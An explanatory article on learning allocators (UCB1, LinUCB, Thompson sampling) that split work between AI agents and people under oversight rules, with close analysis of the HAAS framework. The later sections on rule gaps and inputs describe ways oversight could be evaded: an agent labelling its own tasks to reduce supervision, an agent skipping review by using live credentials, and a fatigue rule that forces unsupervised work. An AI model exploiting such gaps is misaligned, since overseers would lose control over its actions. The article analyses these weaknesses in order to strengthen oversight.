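# Learning to divide tasks between AI agents and people under oversight limits

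## What does a task allocator decide, and why use a contextual bandit?

A task allocator is a program that decides whether an AI agent, a person, or a set combination of the two does each piece of work as it arrives. For example, a company that maintains a software product might receive one ticket about a misspelt word on a button and another about a crash that nobody can reproduce. An AI agent, here a language model that can read and edit the code and run the tests, could attempt either. For each ticket, the allocator chooses among three broad collaboration modes. In autonomous mode, the agent writes the change, which goes live without human review. In supervised mode, the agent does most of the work and an engineer checks the change before it goes live. In human-only mode, an engineer does the ticket. Finer modes exist, such as one in which an engineer leads and the AI assists.

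Designers used to settle this division in advance. A 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, listed 11 ways in which people or machines did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a sound approximation but records the complaint that it is static. Later schemes used degrees of automation instead of assigning each task wholly to a person or a machine. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these schemes from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation to the five levels of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which run from a user who directs every action to a user who only watches. Such scales name the options but don't provide a method for choosing one for the next ticket. A learning allocator chooses based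 on past results, usually with a contextual bandit.

### The loop

The name "bandit" comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can learn about each one only by paying to play it. In the ticket example, each collaboration mode is an arm. "Contextual" means the allocator has some information about the ticket before it chooses. One round goes as follows.

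1. A ticket arrives and the allocator reads its context: the features visible before work starts, such as the type of request, the part of the code concerned and how clearly the customer has described the problem.
2. The allocator strikes out any mode that an oversight constraint forbids for this ticket. An oversight constraint is a rule or quota that holds whatever the allocator has learned, and the modes left over form the feasible set.
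3. The allocator chooses one mode from the feasible set on the strength of past results.
4. Somebody or something does the work, and the company records outcome signals: test results, the reviewer's verdict, complaints. A fixed formula turns them into a single number, the reward, here between 0 and 1.
5. The allocator updates its estimate for the mode it chose. It learns nothing directly about the others.

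Apart from the filter, *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes the same loop for Yahoo's front page, where the arms were news articles and the reward was a click. The filter interferes little with learning. Li and colleagues already let the set of arms change from round to round, because editors kept adding and removing articles. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, point out that when some options are unavailable, Thompson sampling only needs to be changed to look for the best option among those still available. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), on consulting experts, one of the comparison methods likewise restricts a standard bandit to whichever experts are available.

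Step 5 is awkward because each task shows the result of the chosen option only, which is called bandit feedback. If the agent fixes a ticket alone and the customer is content, nobody finds out whether an engineer would have done it better. This forces a trade-off. An allocator that always picks the mode with the best record (exploitation) may be relying on a poor estimate. The only remedy is to try a mode that does not look best (exploration), which may reduce the immediate reward.

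How much context adds depends on whether the best choice differs between tasks. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, formalize this for two agents with a gap $\Delta(x) = \mu_1(x) - \mu_2(x)$, where $\mu_a(x)$ is agent $a$'s expected reward on a task with features $x$. If the gap is positive on some tasks and negative on others, assigning tasks by context beats sending them all to the agent that is better overall. If one agent is at least as good on every task, and nothing limits how much work it can take, it should get all the work. In their example, which uses two older language models on multiple-choice questions, LLaMa-13B was right 47% of the time overall and Cohere Small 32%, yet Cohere Small did better on college chemistry. In the Yahoo study, which used more than 33 million recorded events, Li and colleagues' contextual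 method got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit without context. That is good evidence that context can help, though clicks on news articles are very different from software changes.

### Measuring what the learning costs

Exploration has a price, and the standard measure of it is regret: the reward lost compared with a stated reference policy. In the simplest case, without context, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, use as their reference a policy that plays the best arm every time. Write $\mu_j$ for the true mean reward of arm $j$, $\mu^*$ for the highest of these means, and $T_j(n)$ for the number of times the learner has chosen arm $j$ in $n$ rounds. Then

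$$\text{regret}(n) = \mu^* n - \sum_j \mu_j\, \mathbb{E}[T_j(n)].$$

If supervised work has a true mean reward of 0.70 per ticket and human-only work 0.60, each ticket sent to a person adds 0.10 to the regret. With context, regret is measured against a stricter reference, the best arm for each ticket. Where the rules forbid autonomous work on some tickets, the sensible comparison is with the best policy in the feasible set. A company cannot measure its regret on a live system because it doesn't know the true means, so regret is used in proofs and simulations.

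### Three ways to choose

A greedy allocator picks the mode with the highest estimated average reward, and it can get stuck on a bad one. Russo and colleagues simulated three options with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the worst option succeeds on its first two tries, its estimate rises while the untried options stay at the starting guess of 0.5, so the greedy rule keeps choosing it. Its estimate then settles near 0.7, still above 0.5, and the better options are never tried. A common fix, ε-greedy, chooses at random a small fraction of the time, but this wastes trials on options already known to be bad.

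UCB1, from Auer and colleagues, adds a bonus for ignorance. The letters stand for "upper confidence bound". For each mode $k$ it computes

$$\text{score}_k = \bar{r}_k + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_k}},$$

where $\bar{r}_k$ is the mode's average reward so far, $n_k$ the number of times the allocator has tried it, $N$ the total number of tasks so far, and $C$ an exploration constant (in the original, $\sqrt{2}$). The mode with the highest score gets the task. The bonus shrinks as a mode accumulates tries and creeps up while the allocator neglects it. A mode can therefore win for one of two reasons: it has done well, or the allocator knows little about it. If it wins out of ignorance and turns out badly, its score falls.

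Suppose the company has put 32 tickets through the three modes and sets $C = 1$.

| Mode | Tries | Mean reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 20 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 1.12 |
| Supervised | 10 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Human-only | 2 | 0.60 | 1.32 | 1.92 |

Ticket 33 goes to a person, although human-only work has the worst average reward. If human-only tickets keep averaging 0.60, tickets 34 to 38 also go to people, and ticket 39 goes to supervised mode. No reward can exceed 1, so a score above 1 is not a forecast of the reward.

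Auer and colleagues proved that, with their constant, expected regret after $n$ rounds is at most

$$8\sum_{j:\,\mu_j<\mu^*} \frac{\ln n}{\Delta_j} + \left(1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_j \Delta_j,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the gap between arm $j$ and the best arm. Growth with the logarithm of $n$ is as slow as any method can achieve in general, so the average loss per ticket shrinks towards zero. But the constants are large. Take the averages in the table as the true means. After 1,000 tickets the bound stands at about 3,300, when an allocator that made the worst choice every single time would have lost only 100. The bound does not drop below that worst case until about 52,000 tickets. UCB1 normally does far better than its bound, and a variant that Auer and colleagues tuned to the observed variance did better again in nearly all their simulations, with no proof behind it. Still, a company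 with a few thousand tickets a year gets little from the theorem itself.

UCB1 also ignores context. LinUCB, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps the idea of a bonus and attaches it to a prediction. It assumes that the expected reward of each mode $a$ is a weighted sum of the ticket's features $x$, with unknown weights $\theta_a$. For each mode it keeps a matrix $A_a$, which starts as the identity matrix and gains $xx^\top$ after every ticket done in that mode, and a vector $b_a$, which starts at zero and gains the reward times $x$. The weights come from ridge regression, $\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1}b_a$, and the score is

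$$\text{score}_a = x^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}.$$

The square root is large when the mode has been tried on few tickets like this one. For a simple example, let each ticket be either routine or novel, with one feature for each type, and set $\alpha = 1$. The estimate is then the total reward divided by one plus the number of tries, and the bonus is one divided by the square root of that same denominator. Suppose the 32 tickets divide as follows.

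| Mode | Routine: tries (total reward) | Novel: tries (total reward) | Score if routine | Score if novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 17 (13.0) | 3 (1.0) | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Supervised | 5 (3.8) | 5 (3.0) | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| Human-only | 1 (0.6) | 1 (0.6) | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The totals match the earlier table, but the allocator now sends routine tickets to supervised mode and novel ones to a person. The autonomous mode's average of 0.70 came almost entirely from routine work.

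Real tickets share features, so a result on one ticket also informs the estimate for similar tickets. Li and colleagues found that the advantage over a context-free bandit was greatest when data were scarce, which is encouraging for an organisation with few tickets. However, the method assumes that the expected result is a weighted sum of the ticket's features. If an agent copes with long tickets and with vague tickets but fails on tickets that are both, a model without a feature for the combination can produce a wrong estimate with high confidence. Choosing the constant $\alpha$ also takes judgement. The theoretical value is about 2.4 for 95% confidence, but Li and colleagues warn that it may be too cautious in some applications.

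Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, explores through random draws instead of a bonus. The allocator keeps a probability distribution over each mode's true success rate. If each result is a success or a failure and the prior is uniform, the distribution after $S$ successes and $F$ failures is Beta$(S+1, F+1)$, which narrows as results come in. For each ticket, the allocator draws one value at random from every mode's distribution, chooses the mode with the highest draw, and adds the result to that mode's count. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) extends this to rewards between 0 and 1 by recording a success with probability equal to the reward, and a failure otherwise. It also gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ for $K$ arms and $T$ rounds.

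Russo and colleagues illustrate how Thompson sampling explores with an example like this. Suppose one option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in five tries. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are the probabilities, given the record so far, that each option is the best. The second option gets no further trials because it is clearly worse than the first. The third could still be the best, so it gets trials in proportion to that chance. After the company's 32 tickets, Thompson sampling might or might not choose human-only mode for ticket 33, whereas UCB1 would certainly choose it.

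### Exploring with unsupervised work

In the worked example, the rarely tried mode happened to be the safe one. If the records of the autonomous and human-only modes were swapped, the arithmetic would be the same. Autonomous mode, tried twice with an average of 0.60, would score 1.92, and if that average held, the next six tickets would go live without an engineer having read them. The UCB1 bonus depends on the number of tries, not on how much harm a bad trial could do. A bad trial on a news page means a reader doesn't click, but here it may mean a payment page charges customers twice. UCB1 also explores most at the beginning, when the allocator knows least. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) points out that standard methods in general find a good policy eventually but guarantee nothing about the policies they use before then.

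One response is to limit exploration. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) introduced methods that explore while protecting revenue, and *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extended them to tasks with context. The organisation chooses a baseline, typically its existing practice, and the fraction of the baseline's total reward it is willing to lose. The allocator takes the exploratory option only if its own total reward is sufficiently certain to stay within that limit; otherwise it uses the baseline. Suppose the baseline is human-only work, which earns 0.60 a ticket, and the tolerated loss is 10%. Each human-only ticket then earns 0.06 more than the required minimum of 0.54. An autonomous trial might earn nothing and fall 0.54 short of that minimum, so the allocator needs nine human-only tickets to offset one such trial.

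That slows exploration to a rate a manager could defend. But the protection applies only to the running total, and it counts the worst possible ticket as a zero. An agent that deletes a customer's records does far more damage than a reward of zero reflects, and no budget based on average rewards will prevent it. The filter in step 2 works better for that kind of harm because it removes the option before the learner can choose it.

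The bonus can also favour sending queries to people instead of the AI. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that either answers a query itself or passes it to an expert. The model is scored by a pessimistic estimate of its accuracy, so more uncertainty about that accuracy sends more queries to the expert. This works as exploration in this setting because the expert's review is also what reveals whether the model was right.

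### Why not train once on past tickets?

To train an ordinary classifier to choose the best mode from a ticket's features, a company would need old tickets labelled with their best assignment, and nobody has labelled them. *HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026), a simulated framework for dividing work between people and AI, gives this as its reason for choosing a bandit. Each old ticket went through only one mode, so the records don't show how the other modes would have done. Finding out would mean doing every ticket three times, by different workers each time.

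A contextual bandit can still use supervised methods. LinUCB, for example, is a regression with an added exploration bonus. But unlike a classifier trained on existing records, a bandit affects its own training data, because its choices determine which results it can learn from.

Learning to defer is the best-developed offline alternative. It learns a rule for when a model should defer, which means handing a decision to a person or another expert. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Duy, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard batch form, in which every training example contains the input, the true answer and every expert's prediction. The rule receives a penalty of 1 when the model answers wrongly. When it defers, it receives a penalty for consulting the expert and another if the expert errs. Training finds the rule with the lowest average penalty, and the rule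 then stays fixed. This works for old X-rays, which several radiologists can read again, but it suits tickets badly because one engineer writes the fix and there may be no single true answer to compare it with. Some variants need fewer expert predictions, but they still learn from a fixed set of examples.

Duy and colleagues' version learns while in use. Its only feedback is whether the chosen action was correct, and the available experts can change over time. They prove that its regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, or $\sqrt{T}$ under a further condition. Halving the average regret per task takes eight times as many tasks at the first rate and four times as many at the second.

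A company can test a frozen rule thoroughly before release, and the rule runs no experiments on customers. But it keeps applying old estimates after the tasks, the AI or the people have changed, which is why Wu and colleagues learn each agent's expertise during operation. The two approaches can be combined by using past records to set a bandit's starting beliefs. An allocator that begins with Beta(15, 7) for autonomous mode behaves as if it had already seen 14 successes in 20 tries. In Russo and colleagues' simulations, starting beliefs that matched the problem reduced regret compared with uninformative ones. If the past records overstate the success rate, however, the bandit will start with the same overestimate.

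### When one assignment affects the next

In a bandit, the choice of mode for a ticket affects only that ticket's reward and what the allocator learns. This is a simplification, because sending a ticket to an engineer lengthens the queue for the next one, and a day of hard reviews tires the reviewer.

Full reinforcement learning drops the simplification. It models how each choice changes the situation, called the state, and picks the option with the best total over time. Saketos and colleagues need this because their experts have a queue. Their state consists of the queue's length and the model's confidence in its answer. The best rule sends a query to an expert when the expected cost of an AI error exceeds the cost of the review plus the delay it causes to later queries. The same query could therefore go to an expert when the queue is short and to the AI when it is long.

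Pelechano and colleagues decline full reinforcement learning, however, because it would require a model of how states follow one another and a way to credit a late result to the right earlier choice among many. The harm from exploration is also harder to contain. In a bandit, a bad trial affects only one ticket. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a trial in the full setting can lead to a state from which even the trusted baseline struggles to recover, so the learner cannot guarantee that it will perform at least as well as the baseline at every moment.

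A bandit looks like the right tool for tickets that close within days and barely affect one another, because it needs less data and an engineer can inspect it. It becomes less suitable as human time gets scarce. Adding the length of the review queue to the context helps somewhat, since the allocator can then learn that human review brings less reward when the queue is long, but it still won't account for how its own choices lengthen the queue.

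## How can fixed oversight rules and a learning allocator work together?

HAAS (Human–AI Adaptive Symbiosis), a framework by Pelechano and colleagues, applies oversight rules before a bandit algorithm chooses how to divide the work, and specifies both in enough detail to follow by hand. It simulates one person and one AI agent handling 50 subtasks, half from software engineering and half from manufacturing. For each subtask, HAAS reads the scores and applies the rules. If the rules allow more than one mode, the bandit picks one. HAAS then simulates the work and uses the result to update the bandit and a running model of the person's fatigue, trust and skill.

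### Scoring the task

Each subtask carries five scores between 0 and 1, which its designers assign with a scoring guide: repetitiveness $r$, technical depth $\tau$, creativity $c$, ambiguity $a$ and human interaction $h$. Ambiguity means how far the requirements remain unstated. Human interaction means how much the work calls for negotiation or empathy. A weighted sum turns the scores into an "AI affinity", with these default weights:

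$$\alpha_{\text{AI}} = 0.35\,r + 0.25\,\tau + 0.20\,(1-c) + 0.10\,(1-a) + 0.10\,(1-h).$$

Visual inspection of manufactured parts has the scores 0.75, 0.50, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, so its affinity is

$$0.2625 + 0.125 + 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.085 = 0.7325,$$

or 0.73. HAAS classes anything from 0.70 upwards as AI-centric and anything below 0.45 as human-centric. Finding the root cause of a software bug comes to 0.39, and interviewing stakeholders to 0.23.

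The weights are judgement calls. Repetitiveness gets the largest weight because automation has traditionally targeted rule-bound work. Pelechano and colleagues count technical depth in the AI's favour because, they say, current AI performs strongly on well-structured technical work. They advise safety-critical organisations to treat that weight as a starting point, and they acknowledge that the five scales have not been validated in the field.

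A more serious omission is that the formula has no term for the consequences of mistakes, so inspecting chocolate boxes and inspecting brake discs could get the same five scores. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, first sort tasks by risk and complexity, then use that to decide whether the AI should work alone, assist a person or challenge the person's judgement. HAAS accounts for the stakes later, through the rules and a separate risk score, so a high affinity is not a reason to let a task run unsupervised.

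A bandit algorithm, rather than the affinity, chooses the mode. LinUCB uses the five scores directly as its context and learns its own weights for each mode. HAAS can also run UCB1 or Thompson sampling, with a separate arm for every mode within each task type. In the main simulations, which last eight work cycles, a simple heuristic chooses the mode for the first three cycles so that the bandit has some results to start from.

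### Five modes

HAAS has three shared modes between fully human and fully autonomous work.

| Mode | Arrangement | Person's nominal share |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | The person works alone | 1 |
| Copilot | The person leads and the AI assists | Above 0.5 |
| Peer | Both work in parallel and neither leads | About 0.5 |
| Supervised | The AI leads and the person validates the result before it takes effect | Below 0.5 |
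| Autonomous | The AI works alone | 0 |

The bandit picks the mode, and a formula then sets the exact shares. Peer mode stays at an even split. In copilot mode the AI's share is

$$\sigma_{\text{AI}} = 0.60\,\max(0, f-0.35) + 0.20\,\frac{\tau+a}{2},$$

where $f$ is the person's fatigue on a scale from 0 to 1. HAAS raises the result to 0.20 if it is lower and cuts it to 0.55 if it is higher. A tired person on a complex task can therefore be the nominal lead while the AI does slightly more than half of the work. Pelechano and colleagues accept this on the grounds that the label records who has authority and not who does most of the labour. Supervised mode has its own formula, in which fatigue reduces the person's share.

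### Rules first, then the bandit

The rule engine checks a list of if-then rules in priority order and applies the first one that matches. A rule can test the type of task, the specific subtask or the person's state. It either forces an assignment or sets an autonomy cap, the highest degree of AI independence the bandit may choose. For example, one rule sends every regulatory review to a person, and another puts architecture work in copilot mode for the first two cycles. If no rule matches, a system-wide default cap applies.

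In visual inspection, the choice of mode depends heavily on the kind of rule. Suppose the person's fatigue is 0.50 and LinUCB currently scores human-only mode 0.58, copilot 0.71, peer 0.66, supervised 0.69 and autonomous 0.80. Without restrictions, LinUCB would choose autonomous mode.

Now suppose the first matching rule caps the task at supervised mode. HAAS has a general cap like this, which depends partly on accumulated experience. The engine removes autonomous mode and passes the other four modes to the bandit, which chooses copilot. The copilot formula gives the AI a share of $0.60 \times 0.15 + 0.20 \times 0.35 = 0.16$, which HAAS raises to the minimum of 0.20, so the person does 80% of the work.

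The stronger rule sets in HAAS contain a different rule, which sends all quality inspection to supervised mode. If this rule matches first, the engine returns supervised mode without calling the bandit.

| First matching rule | Modes open | Result | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no cap | All five | Autonomous | 0 |
| Cap at supervised | All except autonomous | Copilot | 0.80 |
| Force supervised | Supervised only | Supervised | 0.10 |

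The supposedly stronger rule has cut the person's share from 80% to 10%. A cap limits only the AI, whereas a forced mode also rules out *more* human involvement. An organisation that wants at least a human check on every inspection should therefore use a cap. It should force the mode only if it has a reason to keep people from doing more.

Under either rule, the AI never inspects a part alone, so the results can't show whether it would have done so safely. If a task is dangerous enough, ruling out a mode in advance is worth this loss of information.

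### What the bandit learns from

HAAS offers several reward formulas, and its main simulations use

$$R = 0.30\,q + 0.20\,(1-\bar t) + 0.10\,(1-\bar c) + 0.40\,W,$$

where $q$ is quality, $\bar t$ and $\bar c$ are time and cost on a 0–1 scale, and $W$ is the person's well-being. Well-being has the largest weight and a formula of its own:

$$W = 1 - 0.35F - 0.20M - 0.25D - 0.10E + 0.10B.$$

$F$ is the person's current fatigue. $M$ is monotony, the fraction of the last five subtasks that went to the same agent without a change of mode. $D$ is accumulated loss of skill. $E$ measures exclusion from interesting work and rises with the share of technically deep or creative subtasks that the AI does alone. The bonus $B$ is the fraction of subtasks in which sharing the work tired the person less than doing it alone would have.

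For example, a subtask might have quality 0.50, time 0.40 and cost 0.20. If it is done when fatigue is 0.60, monotony 0.40, skill loss 0, exclusion 0.20 and the bonus 0.50, well-being is $1 - 0.21 - 0.08 - 0 - 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.74$, and the reward is $0.15 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.296 = 0.646$.

Fatigue has a large effect on the bandit's reward. Its weight is $0.40 \times 0.35 = 0.14$, so a person going from fully rested to exhausted lowers the reward as much as a 0.47 drop in quality. Skill loss looks almost as important in the well-being formula, but it accumulates at only 0.003 per cycle. Even if it accumulated in all eight cycles, it would lower the reward by less than 0.0025. The reward therefore provides almost no incentive to protect skill over that period, and removing skill loss from the simulation made no noticeable difference.

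The bandit also assigns credit wrongly, because the formula uses the level of fatigue and not the change that the latest subtask caused. The same subtask in the same mode earns 0.112 less at a fatigue of 0.9 than at 0.1, and the bandit attributes the difference to the mode it has just chosen, even though earlier assignments caused the fatigue. Having fatigue as an input would help it separate the two effects. HAAS passes the fatigue level to its selection step, but the context that Pelechano and colleagues define for LinUCB contains only the five task scores.

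### Modelling the person

The fatigue, trust and skill figures come from simple update rules. Fatigue rises at a base rate of 0.07 per hour, adjusted for the complexity of the task, and each switch between agents adds 0.015. Rest lowers fatigue by 0.12 per hour but never fully removes it within a session. At the base rate, a fully rested person would need almost 13 hours without a break to reach 0.90.

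Trust in the AI falls at a rate of 0.08 after an error and grows at 0.02 after a success, with a floor of 0.35. Four successes roughly make up for one error, so trust grows in the long run only if the AI succeeds more than 80% of the time. Low trust increases the simulation's penalty for supervised and autonomous assignments. The person's skill starts to fall once the AI has done more than 80% of the work for three consecutive cycles. A "tutor mode" can then return tasks to the person for practice.

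These shapes are plausible, since people do tire and trust does take longer to rebuild than to lose. But Pelechano and colleagues describe the numbers as defaults guided by the literature, not estimates from data. So if a rule depends on a fatigue of 0.90, nobody has tied that number to the condition of an actual worker.

### Can learning break a rule?

Pelechano and colleagues argue that the rule engine works as a hard veto, which the bandit cannot learn its way around. In a narrow sense this is true by construction. Write $x$ for the recorded facts about the task and the person, and $F(x)$ for the feasible set that the rules return. The bandit chooses

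$$m = \arg\max_{k \in F(x)} \text{score}_k,$$

so $m$ always lies in $F(x)$, whatever the scores are. A bandit that has learned complete nonsense still can't select autonomous mode for a task if the rules exclude it. This is a real advantage over putting a penalty for rule-breaking in the reward, since a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh a penalty.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of filter a shield. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) distinguishes a pre-shield, which disables forbidden actions before the controller chooses, from a post-shield, which checks the chosen action and may replace it. HAAS uses a pre-shield. Both types can enforce the same set of permitted actions, but a post-shield complicates how a bandit records rewards. If the bandit proposes autonomous mode and the shield substitutes supervised mode, the bandit has to credit the reward to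 supervised mode.

Shields often come with a stronger guarantee than HAAS can offer. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that takes a model of the environment and a stated danger, such as stepping into lava in a small grid world. It computes the risk of each action in each state and blocks those whose risk is too high. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), a specification yields both a shield and a list of statements that someone must prove to show that the shield is sound. Even then, the proof holds only while the model's assumptions and bounds hold. People wrote HAAS's rules from judgement, without a model of harm, and can prove only that the allocator obeys them. This is probably unavoidable for a software company, because nobody has a reliable model of everything a bad code change might do.

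The veto is only as good as $F$ and $x$, that is, the rules and the facts they work from.

### Gaps and collisions in the rules

Besides the general cap, the benchmark has seven rules for specific task types. At the strictest setting, the software rules cover requirements, architecture, code review, debugging, testing and refactoring. None covers code generation, which includes writing business logic and so could include the code that charges a customer's card. The general cap would still apply, but it relies on a risk score computed from the subtask's complexity and criticality. If someone underrates the criticality because the change seems routine, no task-specific rule will catch the mistake.

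Pelechano and colleagues say they kept the catalogue sparse on purpose, but it also seems to lack a rule that the simulation uses. Their table of subtasks marks running a production cycle as AI-only and attributes such markings to the rule engine, yet no rule in the catalogue, which they call complete, would do this. If the written rules can fail to match the system's behaviour in a research benchmark with seven rules and a cap, a company with hundreds of rules should expect worse mismatches.

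One rule can also block another. At the strictest setting, two rules match architecture design. The rule with priority 20 sends the work to a person, and the rule with priority 40 sends it to supervised mode. Lower numbers go first, so a person does the work. If an administrator swapped the two numbers, the human-only rule would no longer fire, and the system would report no error.

Network firewalls have the same weakness, because they too apply the first rule that matches. Al Farooq, Akash and Sarker (2026), in *Wall-PROV*, call a rule shadowed if an earlier rule with a different action matches all the packets it was meant for. A shadowed rule never applies, so it leaves no entry in the log, but their tool finds it by comparing each logged packet with all of the rules. An allocator's operators could run the same check on past tasks and list every rule that matched a task but wasn't applied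 because an earlier rule matched first.

Expertise does not reliably prevent errors in a set of rules. *Detecting and Resolving Firewall Policy Anomalies* (Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni, 2012) cites one set of firewall policies that contained conflicts even though several administrators, including nine experts, maintained them. It also cites an inspection of policies from different organisations that found security flaws in every one.

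Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing access rules, avoids the problem of order by combining rules differently. As AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains, a request succeeds only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The order of the rules makes no difference, which AWS has proved with automated reasoning. A request that matches no rule fails, whereas an unmatched subtask in HAAS gets the default cap, which can be permissive.

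Cedar returns only yes or no, but a company could query it once for each mode, such as whether a ticket may run autonomously or under supervision. The modes that get a yes form the feasible set. Adding a prohibition could then only shrink the set, wherever in the file an administrator put it. If the set were empty, the ticket would usually go to a person's queue. This default is safe, but it uses human time whenever the rules have a gap. It would still be the better default for work that is hard to undo.

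However, no rule language can check whether a rule matches what its author wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that should allow refunds of $500 or less. The rule printed below that requirement permits only amounts *less than* 500, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake makes the rule too strict, but an engine would enforce a rule that was too permissive just as reliably.

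### Wrong inputs

Even a perfect rule depends on the information the allocator has recorded. Suppose a customer asks for the cancellation terms to be reworded, and the change also alters the date the system takes payment. If the ticket is labelled "documentation", the engine applies the documentation rules. In HAAS, each subtask comes with its type already assigned and the simulator uses the person's exact fatigue level, so the simulations don't test for this kind of failure.

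A person or a program has to label each task. If a language model does it, its mistakes can let tasks escape the oversight they need, and an agent that labels its own tasks can influence how closely people supervise it. It is safer to base the rules on facts that an ordinary program can check, such as which files a change touches or whether the code can move money. The check should run again when the work is done, because the agent may have changed more than the ticket described.

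Splitting work into subtasks creates another gap in oversight, because HAAS applies its rules to one subtask at a time. Several subtasks that each look harmless can add up to a change that no engineer would have approved as a whole.

The system must also enforce the mode the allocator chooses. An agent in supervised mode could still skip review if it had the password to the live system. AWS uses Cedar to apply access rules later in the process, when an agent calls a tool. A company could combine the two layers by having the allocator assign supervised mode and the access rules block the agent from publishing its change until a reviewer approves it.

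### When the supervisor is tired

One of the example rules in HAAS forces autonomous mode once the person's fatigue passes 0.90. Pelechano and colleagues call it a safety exception for an incapacitated operator, not a general preference, and the benchmark's rule catalogue does not include it. The rule still matters because it can remove oversight. A forced assignment overrides the autonomy cap, so the next task goes to the AI without review, however risky it is, unless a higher-priority rule intervenes.

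The rule is understandable, because an exhausted person may do the work badly or miss an obvious error. But while exhaustion makes the human check less valuable, it doesn't make the AI any more reliable than it was an hour earlier, when the same task required a check.

Regulators of partly automated cars chose the opposite response, narrowing what the car may do when the driver stops supervising it. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, in the version on EUR-Lex, applies to cars that steer and control their speed while a driver stays engaged. If the driver remains unavailable after escalating warnings, the car must come to a safe stop. While stopping on a highway, a car that can change lanes by itself may do so only to reach a slower or emergency lane.

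Most software tickets have a safe stop too, since they can wait until morning or go to another engineer. An outage in progress needs immediate action, but a company could let the agent restore the last working version and forbid it to publish anything new. The HAAS rule would be defensible with a similar limit, such as applying only to tasks that already qualified for autonomous mode when the person was rested.

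The exception might not be rare. In the standard manufacturing simulation, mean fatigue under LinUCB was 0.926 without rules and 0.889 under moderate rules, so a trigger at 0.90 would probably have activated regularly.

Supervised mode loosens oversight more gradually. The person's share is

$$\sigma_{\text{H}} = 0.35\,\frac{a+h}{2} - 0.50\,\max(0, f-0.65),$$

with a floor of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.40. Root-cause analysis, with an ambiguity of 0.65 and a human-interaction score of 0.50, gives a rested person a share of 0.20. At a fatigue of 0.80 the share is 0.13, and from about 0.85 it stays at the floor. The mode is still called supervised, and a rule that demands supervision counts as satisfied throughout.

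For many tasks, fatigue doesn't change the person's share. Visual inspection gives $0.35 \times 0.175 = 0.06$ before any deduction, so the person's share is at the floor of 0.10 from the start of the day. The same is true of six of the 13 subtasks that Pelechano and colleagues list as representative. At a fatigue of 0.889, 11 of the 13 are at the floor. The share never reaches the ceiling, because the formula can't produce more than 0.35.

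It is unclear what a share of 0.10 means for safety. If it stood for time, it would allow six minutes of checking for an hour of work, which might be plenty for a photograph of a part but far too little for a change to a payment system. The simulation doesn't resolve this, because it blends the quality of the two agents' work according to their shares and adds a bonus for working together, without modelling whether the reviewer catches a particular error.

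The formula also leaves out how often the AI is wrong and how serious an error would be, both of which ought to determine how much checking a task gets. In *Who Should Do What?*, a 2025 paper on delegation, a coordinator sends each task to the AI, to a person or to human review, and the reviewer's effort changes with the AI's accuracy. In HAAS the share depends on ambiguity, human interaction and fatigue, so an agent that starts making twice as many errors gets no more scrutiny in supervised mode. A better rule would set the minimum amount of review by the stakes of the task. If the only available reviewer were too tired to provide it, the task would wait.

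## What did stricter oversight rules do in simulation?

Pelechano and colleagues tested HAAS with the same learner, LinUCB, under five levels of rules, from L0 (no rules) to L4 (the strictest). They ran this test separately for a simulated software team and a simulated factory. Each run had eight cycles, which they describe as having four subtasks each. They repeated the main runs with 30 random seeds to vary the element of chance in the results.

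L1 and L2 contain only the general cap. It closes autonomous mode when a subtask's risk score is too high or its "autonomy budget" is too low, where

$$\text{budget} = 0.45\,\text{experience} + 0.25\,\text{process maturity} + 0.30\,(1-\text{risk}).$$

At L1, the cap applies when risk is at least 0.72 or the budget is below 0.45. At L2, it applies when risk is at least 0.62 or the budget is below 0.58. For example, if experience, maturity and risk are all 0.50, the budget is also 0.50, so the AI may work alone at L1 but not at L2. L3 tightens the cap further and requires supervised mode for high-impact work such as debugging and quality inspection. L4 also assigns the most critical work, such as requirements analysis and safety supervision, to a person.

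| Level | Software: autonomous | Software: cost per feature | Software: fatigue | Factory: autonomous | Factory: cost per batch | Factory: fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55.5% | €161 | 0.73 | 40.1% | €147 | 0.93 |
| L1 | 55.0% | €162 | 0.74 | 38.7% | €145 | 0.91 |
| L2 | 22.7% | €185 | 0.74 | 14.7% | €151 | 0.89 |
| L3 | 0% | €199 | 0.76 | 3.1% | €139 | 0.84 |
| L4 | 0% | €244 | 0.96 | 3.1% | €145 | 0.89 |

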